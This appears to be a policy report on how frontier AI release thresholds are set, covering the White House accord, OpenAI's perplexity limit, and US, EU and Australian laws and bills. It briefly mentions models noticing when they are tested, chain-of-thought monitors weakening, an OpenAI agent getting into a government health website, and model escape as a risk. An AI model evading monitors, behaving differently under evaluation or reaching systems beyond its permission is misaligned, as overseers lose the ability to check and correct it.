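2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls independently.
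4. An independent committee of the board oversees the whole arrangement.

The accord contains no release threshold. It does not name a level of capability or require a company to delay a model. Its wording also limits the auditor. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text, under which the auditor assesses whether controls "are operating as intended". The company decides what its controls are intended to do, so if it designs a filter to stop half of all dangerous requests and the filter does so, an auditor could truthfully report that it works.

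Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Zuckerberg considered it a significant step that every major US developer had promised several layers of audits, and called it a starting point for industry standards. The promise of outside audits does go further than the Seoul commitments of 2024, which Meta, xAI and the three companies planning SAFA had all signed, and which only committed developers to considering outside evaluations as appropriate.

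The Cato Institute, which generally opposes regulation, makes a more detailed case for the accord. It supports combining flexible rules with independent auditors, and it thinks a public promise gives the government a means of enforcement. If a company breaks the promise, the FTC might be able to act against it for misleading the public. The institute also notes that nobody has defined "robust" controls or said whether a good audit protects a company from legal action. It adds that a developer founded next year would not have signed the accord, and that smaller companies had no part in writing rules that courts might later treat as standard practice.

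The threat of FTC enforcement would give the accord some force, but it would also give developers a reason to keep their promises vague rather than set a precise threshold. A company that promises to withhold any model that completes a certain simulated attack is easy to sue if it releases one, while a company that promises "robust controls" can dispute what "robust" means.

The six companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a single testing method. SAFA could supply both. Under the accord, each company needs an auditor, and SAFA would determine who is qualified. But no public document connects the two plans, and the companies could end up with two sets of standards, one from the group of three and another from the group of six.

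The larger group would give Meta and xAI a say and reduce the chance of a threshold slanted against either of them. It might also settle on a laxer threshold, because all six companies would have to accept it. Nvidia could add to the pressure for a laxer threshold, since it sells chips to AI developers and would probably lose sales if they slowed down.

Neither group has a government supervisor with legal power over it. On 22 September, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI, according to Stan, but the accord does not provide for any. In October Trump chose four officials to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. They include FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson, who had been very suspicious of the developers' request for an antitrust exemption, and Jay Clayton, who knows how the government supervises FINRA because he chaired the SEC during Trump's first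 term. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force has no statutory authority. It can ask SAFA or the accord's signatories to change a standard, but it cannot reject one.

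## OpenAI's proposal to set common limits by perplexity

SAFA's founders have not said which test result should make a developer stop. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. They would also agree on a level that none of them will pass until they have better ways to monitor what such models do. The limit would apply to development, so it would also cover models that a company trains but never releases.

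### How to calculate perplexity

Pretraining, the first stage of training, produces a base model that predicts the next token of text or code. In later stages, called post-training, the developer teaches the model to follow instructions and reason through problems. Pachocki's figures describe only the base model.

To measure perplexity, testers use held-out data, meaning text that the developer kept out of training. They record the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and take the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The result is close to 0 if the model was nearly certain of the token and large if the model thought it unlikely. The average over all tokens is the cross-entropy loss:

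*L* = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *pᵢ* is the probability the model assigned to token *i* given the tokens before it. Perplexity is *e* to the power *L*, as AI Tower's *Perplexity* explains, so *L* is its logarithm, or log-perplexity.

Suppose a model reads the line of code "return total / count" as four tokens.

| Token | Probability the model gave it | −ln *p* |
|---|---|---|
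| return | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| total | 0.10 | 2.303 |
| / | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| count | 0.80 | 0.223 |

The last column adds up to 4.605. Dividing by four gives a loss of about 1.15 and a perplexity of about 3.2. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among roughly three equally likely tokens. Half of the loss comes from "total", because a program could return almost anything.

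Small differences in loss matter because they add up over a text. Over 100 tokens, a model with a loss of 0.76 gives the actual text about 3.3 million times the probability that a model with a loss of 0.91 gives it.

### What OpenAI published

Pachocki released a chart of the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI base models on one fixed set of held-out data. According to *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026), the chart runs from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased internal model. Pachocki also linked some of the scores to abilities OpenAI saw at the time. Most of the details below come from the Free Press Journal, which published the fullest press account.

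| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI saw or expects |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 could usefully reason step by step in writing |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.2 | Powerful new abilities appeared in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | A model began to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 2.0 | Pachocki expects more new abilities but does not know what they will be |

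OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year. When it switched to a model at about 0.76, answers came one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in AI research, where simple ideas have often gone unnoticed for years. He warns that AI could produce a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining "as soon as 2027".

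Progress has already sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. At the later rate, a developer at 0.76 would reach 0.70 in less than five months. OpenAI attributes the change mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models.

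### The limit and the milestone

Pachocki wants an industry standard that sets a first limit and states what developers must achieve before they go beyond it, with further limits to follow. He gives the example of developing a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. He expects current methods of checking models to become less effective, partly because models are getting better at noticing when they are being tested. He also wants developers to agree, before anyone uses a model in the range from 0.68 to 0.70, on how to evaluate such models and look for flaws in their safety cases.

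In its statement of 30 November, OpenAI adopted this as company policy. The policy rests on the principles that there should be evolving limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, and that developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each capability threshold. The company called perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and wants to use it alongside other evaluations. Because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable, OpenAI thinks the criteria for passing the first threshold should focus on monitorability, meaning how well overseers can tell what a model is doing and why.

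Most of the rule is still unspecified. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how it would be measured or who would verify it. Pachocki doesn't give a number for the limit either. He expects new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but that doesn't necessarily mean he would stop there.

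The choice of milestone could favor some developers over others. Suppose the milestone is a monitor that catches 99% of deliberate misbehavior by reading a model's written reasoning. A developer whose models write out most of their reasoning could reach that milestone more easily than one whose models reason more internally. OpenAI says the standards must accommodate different technical approaches. But the developer that failed might have the more dangerous model, so the rule wouldn't be unfair just because it stopped that developer.

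### Why use a measure that doesn't name a danger

A perplexity limit doesn't measure whether a model can build a weapon or break into a network, so it differs from the capability thresholds in the developers' existing frameworks. Nor could anyone set it by the method Koessler and colleagues recommend, which is to work backwards from harm. Pachocki concedes that it was not obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which perplexity scores. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted this, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

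That ignorance is also the best argument for the proposal. Testers can only find the abilities they look for, and Pachocki says developers may not be testing today for whatever appears at 0.70. A limit on general predictive ability would make developers stop and test before they reached a level nobody has examined, even if the next dangerous ability were in a field that no framework covers.

Perplexity also has an advantage over compute, the other general measure. If a developer trains an equally good model with half the computing power, a compute threshold may no longer cover it, but its perplexity stays the same. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus made this point in a personal capacity, in remarks that Mowshowitz quotes. Tenobrus was unsure perplexity was exactly the right measure for slowing development, but considered it much better than compute alone because much of the recent acceleration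 seems to come from more efficient training.

Loss is harder to forecast than compute, but it usually falls fairly smoothly as a developer adds computing power, so the developer can estimate the final loss and watch the model approach the limit during training. This makes a loss limit a more practical signal to stop training than a test of hacking ability, which a model may fail for months and then suddenly pass.

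Perplexity therefore seems best suited to be a first filter, the role Koessler and colleagues give to compute. OpenAI proposes a stronger use, a perplexity limit that would halt development. The phrase "and other measurements" in Pachocki's proposal would allow capability tests to be used alongside perplexity in deciding when to halt.

### How equal models can fall on opposite sides of a limit

Loss per token depends on how the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, splits the text, and developers use different tokenizers. Suppose developers A and B have models that predict a text equally well, so that each gives the whole text the same probability. A's tokenizer divides the text into 1,000 tokens and B's into 900.

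| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss on the text | 760 | 760 |
| Number of tokens | 1,000 | 900 |
| Loss per token | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Under a limit of 0.80 | Must stop | May continue |

B is allowed to continue only because its tokenizer produces 10% fewer tokens. The gap of 0.08 equals about half a year of progress at the rate Cotra and colleagues measured for 2026, or almost four years at the earlier rate.

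Anthropic could be in A's position. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out on the day of the announcement that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models have a lower loss per token and would look closer to any fixed limit. For instance, if Anthropic's tokenizer produced 20% more tokens than OpenAI's, a common limit of 0.70 would stop Anthropic at a level that OpenAI would record as 0.84. OpenAI could keep training to 0.70, well past the level at which its model began to solve open mathematical problems.

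Three OpenAI employees quickly replied that the company had not made a specific proposal and that it would be easy to adjust for different tokenizers. Davidmanheim acknowledged that the proposal leaves room for this, but objected that competitors shouldn't have to explain why a rule needs adjusting to be fair. Nothing suggests that OpenAI picked the measure to hurt Anthropic, though a company can easily end up with a biased measure by publishing the one it already uses. Pachocki says he reported results on the main dataset OpenAI had been tracking, and he lists the difficulty of comparing companies among the measure's weaknesses.

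The test data could slant the result in the other direction. OpenAI's figures come from held-out data from its own codebase. OpenAI can train its models on similar code, while its rivals have never seen any of it. An equally capable rival would probably get a higher loss on this data, so OpenAI would reach the limit first. The data would also make OpenAI look further ahead than it is, which could help it attract customers and investors.

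Measuring loss on one fixed text also can't separate a model's quality from its training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined training methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. They decided they couldn't compare the resulting models by their loss on a fixed dataset, so they used ten fairly easy benchmarks instead. In their small-scale experiments, better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If that also holds at the frontier, developers differ most in their training data, which is also what makes their losses hardest to compare.

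OpenAI's own chart may be distorted because the company switched to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o. It has published an extended version of that tokenizer with about 200,000 different tokens. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary usually produces fewer tokens, which raises the loss per token. If OpenAI didn't correct for the switch, the chart would understate its progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz reports this concern, along with the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts Ord's explanation but considers it possible, since OpenAI admits that it had only a small amount of held-out data.

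### A fairer test

Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes in the text easily solves the tokenizer problem, because the byte count is the same whichever tokenizer a model uses. If the text in the example takes up 4,000 bytes, both models have a loss of 0.19 per byte, so they fall on the same side of any per-byte limit.

The developers would also need a shared test set that none of them had written or seen. An outside body could collect unpublished text, keep it secret so that nobody could train on it, and replace it regularly. The set would have to include more than code, because a model that predicts biology papers unusually well might be dangerous in ways that a software test would miss. Pachocki also concedes that code was a poor guide to the general ability of older models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3. Separate limits for code, science and ordinary prose would reveal differences between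 a model's abilities in these areas, but the developers would have more limits to disagree about.

An outside body would have to run the test on each company's base model, because post-training changes the probabilities that a model gives to text, and a score from the finished product would measure something different. Companies rarely release their base models to the public, and a developer that wanted to look less capable could submit an older one. The outside body would therefore need access to training records as well as the test set. SAFA could do this if its members agreed, since its reported tasks already include setting benchmarks.

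A shared test would still leave the differences in training data that troubled Patel and Han. Two models that are equally capable overall could score differently because one was trained on more text like the test's. A varied and secret test set reduces this advantage but can't remove it. The limit would need a margin wide enough to allow for the remaining advantage, or developers would have to use the limit only to trigger other tests.

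### Reasoning and the unknown floor

Pachocki concedes the proposal's most important weakness. Models became far more capable when they learned to reason step by step before answering, but this did not reduce their perplexity. A developer that reached the limit could therefore leave its base model alone and continue to improve it through post-training. The rule would be least restrictive for the company that was best at post-training.

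OpenAI's history shows how much progress such a limit can miss. According to Mowshowitz, the chart shows little difference between the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go far below GPT-4's perplexity, the limit would have had almost no effect on OpenAI for most of that time. It would restrict developers more now because base models are improving quickly again, but they could respond by moving money and computing power back into post-training.

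Pachocki also concedes that nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach. Some of what a programmer writes is unpredictable, so the loss can't fall to zero. As models approach this floor, each small improvement may represent a larger gain in ability. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 covers 23% of the remaining distance if the floor is 0.50, but 55% if it is 0.65. A limit that looks cautious with the lower floor could be reckless with the higher one, and whoever writes the standard would have to choose a limit without knowing which is right. Mint also quotes Pachocki as admitting that perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about.

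### Could a developer fake a worse score?

Developers usually try to do well on benchmarks, but under this limit a higher loss would allow them to continue. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) suggest in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a developer could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter "Z". Such a model would do badly on any test text containing that letter.

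Suppose a model has a true loss of 0.70 and one token in 100 contains a "z". If its developer makes the model give each of those tokens a probability of one in a billion, the loss on them rises to 20.7 and the average rises to 0.90. The model now looks about as capable as GPT-4 but may be nearly as useful as before. An evaluator who looked at the individual tokens would notice this immediately. It would be harder to catch a developer that left certain kinds of text out of training because it expected them to be in the test.

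Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, also thinks developers could easily raise perplexity without much harm to the abilities they care about. Davidmanheim replied that deliberate sabotage would be simple but that most other plausible measures are easier to game. Larsen and colleagues similarly consider perplexity harder to manipulate than a promise to write an adequate safety case, because it is at least a definite number.

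Stein-Perlman objects more broadly that developers could continue their research while they waited at the limit. They would build up better training methods, which could lead to a sudden jump when the limit lifted or another country stole them. He also doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to resume. He would prefer caps on computing power, or a compulsory delay between building a model and using it.

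Larsen and colleagues examined a simple version of the proposal, in which developers would not train models with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They concluded that it would be good, but not as good as other ways to slow development, and that it could be part of a larger set of rules. Ajeya Cotra of METR was more positive. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, she called perplexity a natural measure to track and set limits around, and hoped that other companies would publish theirs.

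### The cost of publishing and the rivals' response

Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the scores gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* says that developers usually guard such figures as trade secrets, and Raschka calls the disclosure "great and rare transparency". Raschka also sees the scores as evidence that pretraining has not plateaued, so a disclosure meant to help slow development could also encourage competitors to invest in pretraining.

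The proposed limit's burden on OpenAI doesn't prove that the limit is fair, but the publication makes the limit's effects on the company easier to check. OpenAI included an unreleased model in its chart, which makes it harder for the company to present a limit that benefits it as a sacrifice. Outsiders still have to trust the company's scores, because only OpenAI has the code and the base models.

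Unless it has information that it hasn't shared, OpenAI also can't tell which developers a limit would hurt, because the other companies' scores are secret. Suppose OpenAI's best model is at 0.72 and a rival's is at 0.80, on a comparable scale. A limit of 0.70 would stop OpenAI within weeks at the 2026 rate, and the rival would have about six more months to catch up. If the rival were already at 0.69, the same limit would stop its next model and give OpenAI a chance to catch up.

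None of Anthropic, Google and Meta seems to have publicly accepted the proposal by early December. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) noted that neither OpenAI's post nor TechCrunch's report on it described any other developer agreeing. Amodei's essay, published the same day as OpenAI's 30 November statement, called for legal requirements instead. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has said it prefers tests of specific capabilities but has not named a concrete alternative to perplexity. He called on Anthropic and Google to publish their scores even if nobody can compare them with OpenAI's yet, because the trend in a company's own scores is informative by itself.

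Outsiders may already have seen some of Anthropic's figures. According to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's staff wrote a detailed report on how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, but the public version omits key findings. Mowshowitz also reports that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin strongly suspects the full report includes equivalent perplexity scores, though Calvin told readers he had no private information.

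Altman called Pachocki's post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while, and connected it to the White House Accord. Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI also signed the accord, so they already have a forum where they could discuss a perplexity limit. Before choosing a number, they would need to measure their models on the same text and in the same units.

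## Thresholds written into law

OpenAI's perplexity limit and any standard that SAFA set would bind only the developers that agreed to them. A statute can bind other developers too, but the AI laws passed so far mostly let each developer set its own release threshold. These laws specify which companies must comply, usually by training compute and revenue, and require each one to publish a threshold and follow it.

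| Law or proposal | Who must comply | Who fixes the release threshold | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Developers of models above 10^25 training operations, or of others that the European Commission designates | The developer, subject to the Commission's review | The Commission |
| SB 53, California | Developers above 10^26 operations; the main duties also require $500 million in yearly revenue | The developer | Nobody, under this law |
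| RAISE Act, New York | Much the same as in California | The developer | Nobody, under this law |
| Australia's plan | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | In the framework behind it, developers above 10^25 operations with $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending | The statute | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |
| Amodei's five principles | Frontier companies | A qualified government agency | Regulators |

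The compute figures in the second column determine when a developer's duties begin. They aren't release thresholds, because a model far above them can still go on sale.

### Developers' own thresholds with legal force

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that includes the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than $1 billion in damage or to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It specifies the harms to consider, but not which test result should hold up a release. A developer can amend its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

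The main thing the law adds to a voluntary framework is a penalty for breaking it. When Anthropic endorsed the bill in 2025, it wrote that the requirements would formalize practices it and many other frontier companies already followed. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* lists further duties, such as reporting security incidents within 15 days and sharing internal assessments in confidence. Much as Salop and Scheffman would predict, a law like this costs Anthropic little and costs more for a rival that has published nothing, though that rival is also the company that most needs a rule.

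California can fine a developer at most $1 million per violation. In the earlier example, an eight-week delay cost a developer $400 million. A developer that cared only about money would therefore release its model even if it had to pay fines for a hundred violations. Bad publicity and lawsuits from injured people are probably stronger deterrents.

When the law penalizes developers for breaking their commitments, it also gives them a reason to commit to less. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. He concludes that the company is willing to make one submission for the law and another "for real". OpenAI also has a separate document for legal requirements. There is an innocent explanation, since the law's definitions differ from the companies' own.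 But a company with two documents can advertise a strict threshold that no court will enforce and give the state a looser one.

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments with legislators. The amended law follows California's approach. It drops the ban and leaves each developer to write its own release threshold. From 1 January 2027, developers will have to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations.

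### Europe's power to overrule the developer

The European Union's AI Act also starts from the developer's own threshold. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk, and a Code of Practice explains how. Most large developers have signed the code, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

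Signatories define their own "systemic risk tiers", which must be measurable and based on what a model can do. At least one tier must lie above the model's current level. Signatories must also add a safety margin, and Ziosi and colleagues found that companies often omit one. A signatory may go ahead with a model only if it judges the model's risks acceptable by these criteria.

The Code also sets a minimum list of dangers, so signatories can't leave out inconvenient ones. The list covers loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In Europe, Anthropic therefore needs a criterion for cyberattacks, although its Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold. But the Code lets each company decide how much hacking ability is too much, so Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can each choose a different level.

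Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts it appoints, and ask the developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual sales of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million, which is more than the $400 million that the delay costs in the example.

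A European developer writes the first draft of its threshold, and an official can reject it. The Commission can also compare the drafts, because every signatory has to submit its framework. A developer whose cyber tier was much higher than everyone else's would at least have to explain why. But the Code does not oblige the Commission to make the tiers consistent, and the Commission would need good technical staff to win an argument with a developer about its own model.

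### Australia's undecided threshold

On 10 November 2026 the Australian government announced that it would legislate mandatory protections for all frontier AI companies operating in the country. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) sets out six duties. Companies would have to:

- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks;
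- allow independent evaluation;
- notify the government of incidents rapidly;
- publish safety and security frameworks;
- respond to updated standards as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. The plan followed an incident in which an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health website. The government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of that incident on the day of the announcement.

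The government hasn't published a bill or said which companies and models the law would cover. Piper Alderman expects it to define coverage by compute, capability, revenue or some other measure. The fifth duty resembles California's law, under which companies write their own thresholds. The sixth could go further if the regulator used the updated standards to set a common limit. Australia is a small market for these companies, so a developer that disliked the limit might keep a model out of the country.

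### Anthropic's draft bill

Developers have begun to draft legislation themselves. On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would require developers to test their models, publish the results, report incidents and hire outside evaluators. It would also set a threshold at which the government could intervene.

Under that threshold, as summarized in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only if it foresaw a near-term danger that the model would cause over $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Exame's *Proposta da Anthropic para regular IA vira alvo de críticas* (2026) adds a fourth cause, automated research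 that makes one of the others worse. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026), which the company describes as the basis of the bill, covers the same four categories.

Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government couldn't act on a model likely to kill only a few people, or on one used for fraud. The word "imminent" seems a bigger problem than the size of the harm, because a risk can be significant for years without being imminent. The bill's figures of $1 billion and 50 people come from Californian law, and OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is far higher. But the test in California's law is whether a risk is foreseeable and material. The June framework would have let an agency act when an evaluation found a "significant" risk of catastrophe, or when a developer hadn't given its evaluator enough time or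 access.

The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court in Washington for the order and explain why nothing less restrictive would work. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the judge would decide "without deference" to the department or to the outside evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft doesn't tell the judge to weigh the harm of not blocking it. The omission matters less because a judge who reaches that step has already found an imminent catastrophe, but the draft still lists only reasons to refuse the order after the department has met the other requirements.

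No other federal agency could suspend a model under the bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Exame says the draft preserves powers the government has under other laws. If so, the Commerce Department might still be able to use export controls without going to a judge first, as it did against Claude Fable 5 in June.

The draft contains a risk threshold, which Koessler and colleagues considered too uncertain to decide releases by itself. It puts the burden of proof on the government, so a developer may release a model if the department can't prove how dangerous it is.

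### Coverage and state law

The June framework applies to a developer only if it trains models with more than 10^25 operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026) reports that David Sacks complained that the bill's lower threshold for counting as a frontier developer could cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups.

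Whether he is right depends on the financial test. Suppose a start-up trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations, earns $300 million and spends $600 million on research. It is above the compute threshold but below both financial ones, so a bill that kept the framework's test would exempt it. The test therefore protects newcomers better than a compute threshold alone would, which makes the bill a poor way to keep them out. But it also exempts a small company whose model is dangerous. Anthropic says that the compute needed to train dangerous models may fall over time, and suggests a capability threshold that could be added later.

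Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the bill would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety and civil rights. Hashim names SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law among the laws the bill would replace. The bill would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of a catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks it could therefore make a dangerous model harder to block than it is today.

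Anthropic had opposed such a trade in June. Its framework said that Congress should override state law only if it enacted a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, replied that the draft was weaker than the framework and in some places weaker than existing state laws, including on internal use and reporting deadlines. In remarks included in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he argued that by Anthropic's own standard the bill shouldn't override state law at all.

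Many critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. That bill would also override some state laws, but it would license evaluators, let the Commerce Department write detailed rules and allow the commerce secretary to restrict a model by emergency order. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considered Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" and credited the company for proposing one at all. He agreed that it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act but thought its rules on evaluators' access to information were better.

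Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, responded two days after the leak in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the company would make it clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. Anthropic also promised to look again at the risk thresholds. No revised bill appears to have come out by early December.

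### Amodei's five principles

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei's essay of 30 November took a noticeably stricter position. It is an outline for a law and contains no statutory text. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Mynavi News both summarize its five principles:

1. Developers assess the risks of a new frontier model when they start to train it and when they start to use it internally, as well as at release. They also report serious incidents.
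2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test and audit models. Regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk.
3. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.
4. A developer waits 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to advance the next generation. An agency can extend the wait, and safety work is exempt.
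5. Regulators can block a model that passes a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security.

The fourth principle concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the proposed wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it would keep the process from accelerating out of control and give people time to study each model. The wait would be four to six times as long as the 14 days Anthropic now imposes on itself. A company that released a new generation every six months would be unable to use its newest model for this kind of research for between a third and half of each cycle, though it could keep using the older one.

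The fifth principle replaces the draft bill's risk threshold with a capability threshold, which Amodei prefers to a cap on computing power. A qualified agency would set the threshold. Amodei suggests the government's renamed testing center for this role but doesn't propose any values. The center would need much more money and staff to set such a threshold without relying on the developers.

Amodei also changed his company's position on state law. He wants a federal law to be "primarily" a floor that states can exceed in most areas, and he says that complying with it shouldn't protect a company from being sued. Critics still find the essay too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". Congress would then be setting a release threshold, but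 someone would still have to decide which test shows that a model has reached it.

### One model under three texts

Suppose a developer with sales of $20 billion trains a model, Q, with 3 × 10^26 operations. Q completes four of ten simulated attacks on a power grid, and the developer's own threshold is five. An outside evaluator estimates that if the developer gives everyone access to Q, there is a 10% chance that someone will use it within a year for an attack that does $5 billion of damage. Nobody knows of any plot. Q is also much better at AI research than the previous model, and the developer wants to start using it immediately to help develop Q's successor.

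| Text | Before Q helps build its successor | Before Q's public release |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No wait, unless the developer's own framework requires one | Q goes on sale, because four is below the developer's threshold of five |
| Anthropic's draft bill | No wait, unless a judge finds an imminent risk from internal use | Q probably goes on sale, because the government can't show that an attack is imminent |
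| Amodei's principles | The developer waits 60 to 90 days, or longer if the agency says so | The agency can stop Q if its threshold is four or lower and Q's safeguards fall short |

If Q had succeeded six times, SB 53 would require the developer to do whatever its framework prescribes. The developer could also raise the threshold to seven and publish an explanation.

Q could cause well over $1 billion in damage, so it would meet the draft bill's test for the size of the harm unless a judge counted the expected damage, which is only $500 million. The case would then depend on whether the harm was imminent. The department could win if intelligence officers found a group preparing to attack a grid with Q, but a group can't do much with Q until the developer gives it access. A standard that depends on an imminent attack therefore works better for recalling a model than for stopping its release.

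Only Amodei's principles would clearly stop Q at any point, and they specify a number only for the waiting period. Whether Q could be released to the public depends on a threshold that nobody has written. If the agency set it at five in ten, Q would go on sale under these principles too.

### The charge that incumbents are writing the law

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues that rules aimed at companies that can afford large legal teams let the incumbents write them and, in Freedom Bunker's wording, "close the club behind them". The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) similarly argues that large companies can absorb compliance costs and influence common standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged that Anthropic is accused of regulatory capture because it supports regulation.

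Anthropic has influence. It spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones. In September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cited sources who said that a bill by Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Newsquawk later relayed a Punchbowl report that the senators had been close to proposing the bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. These accounts are anonymous, and Anthropic may have had good objections. But if they are correct, one developer delayed the most promising federal bill.

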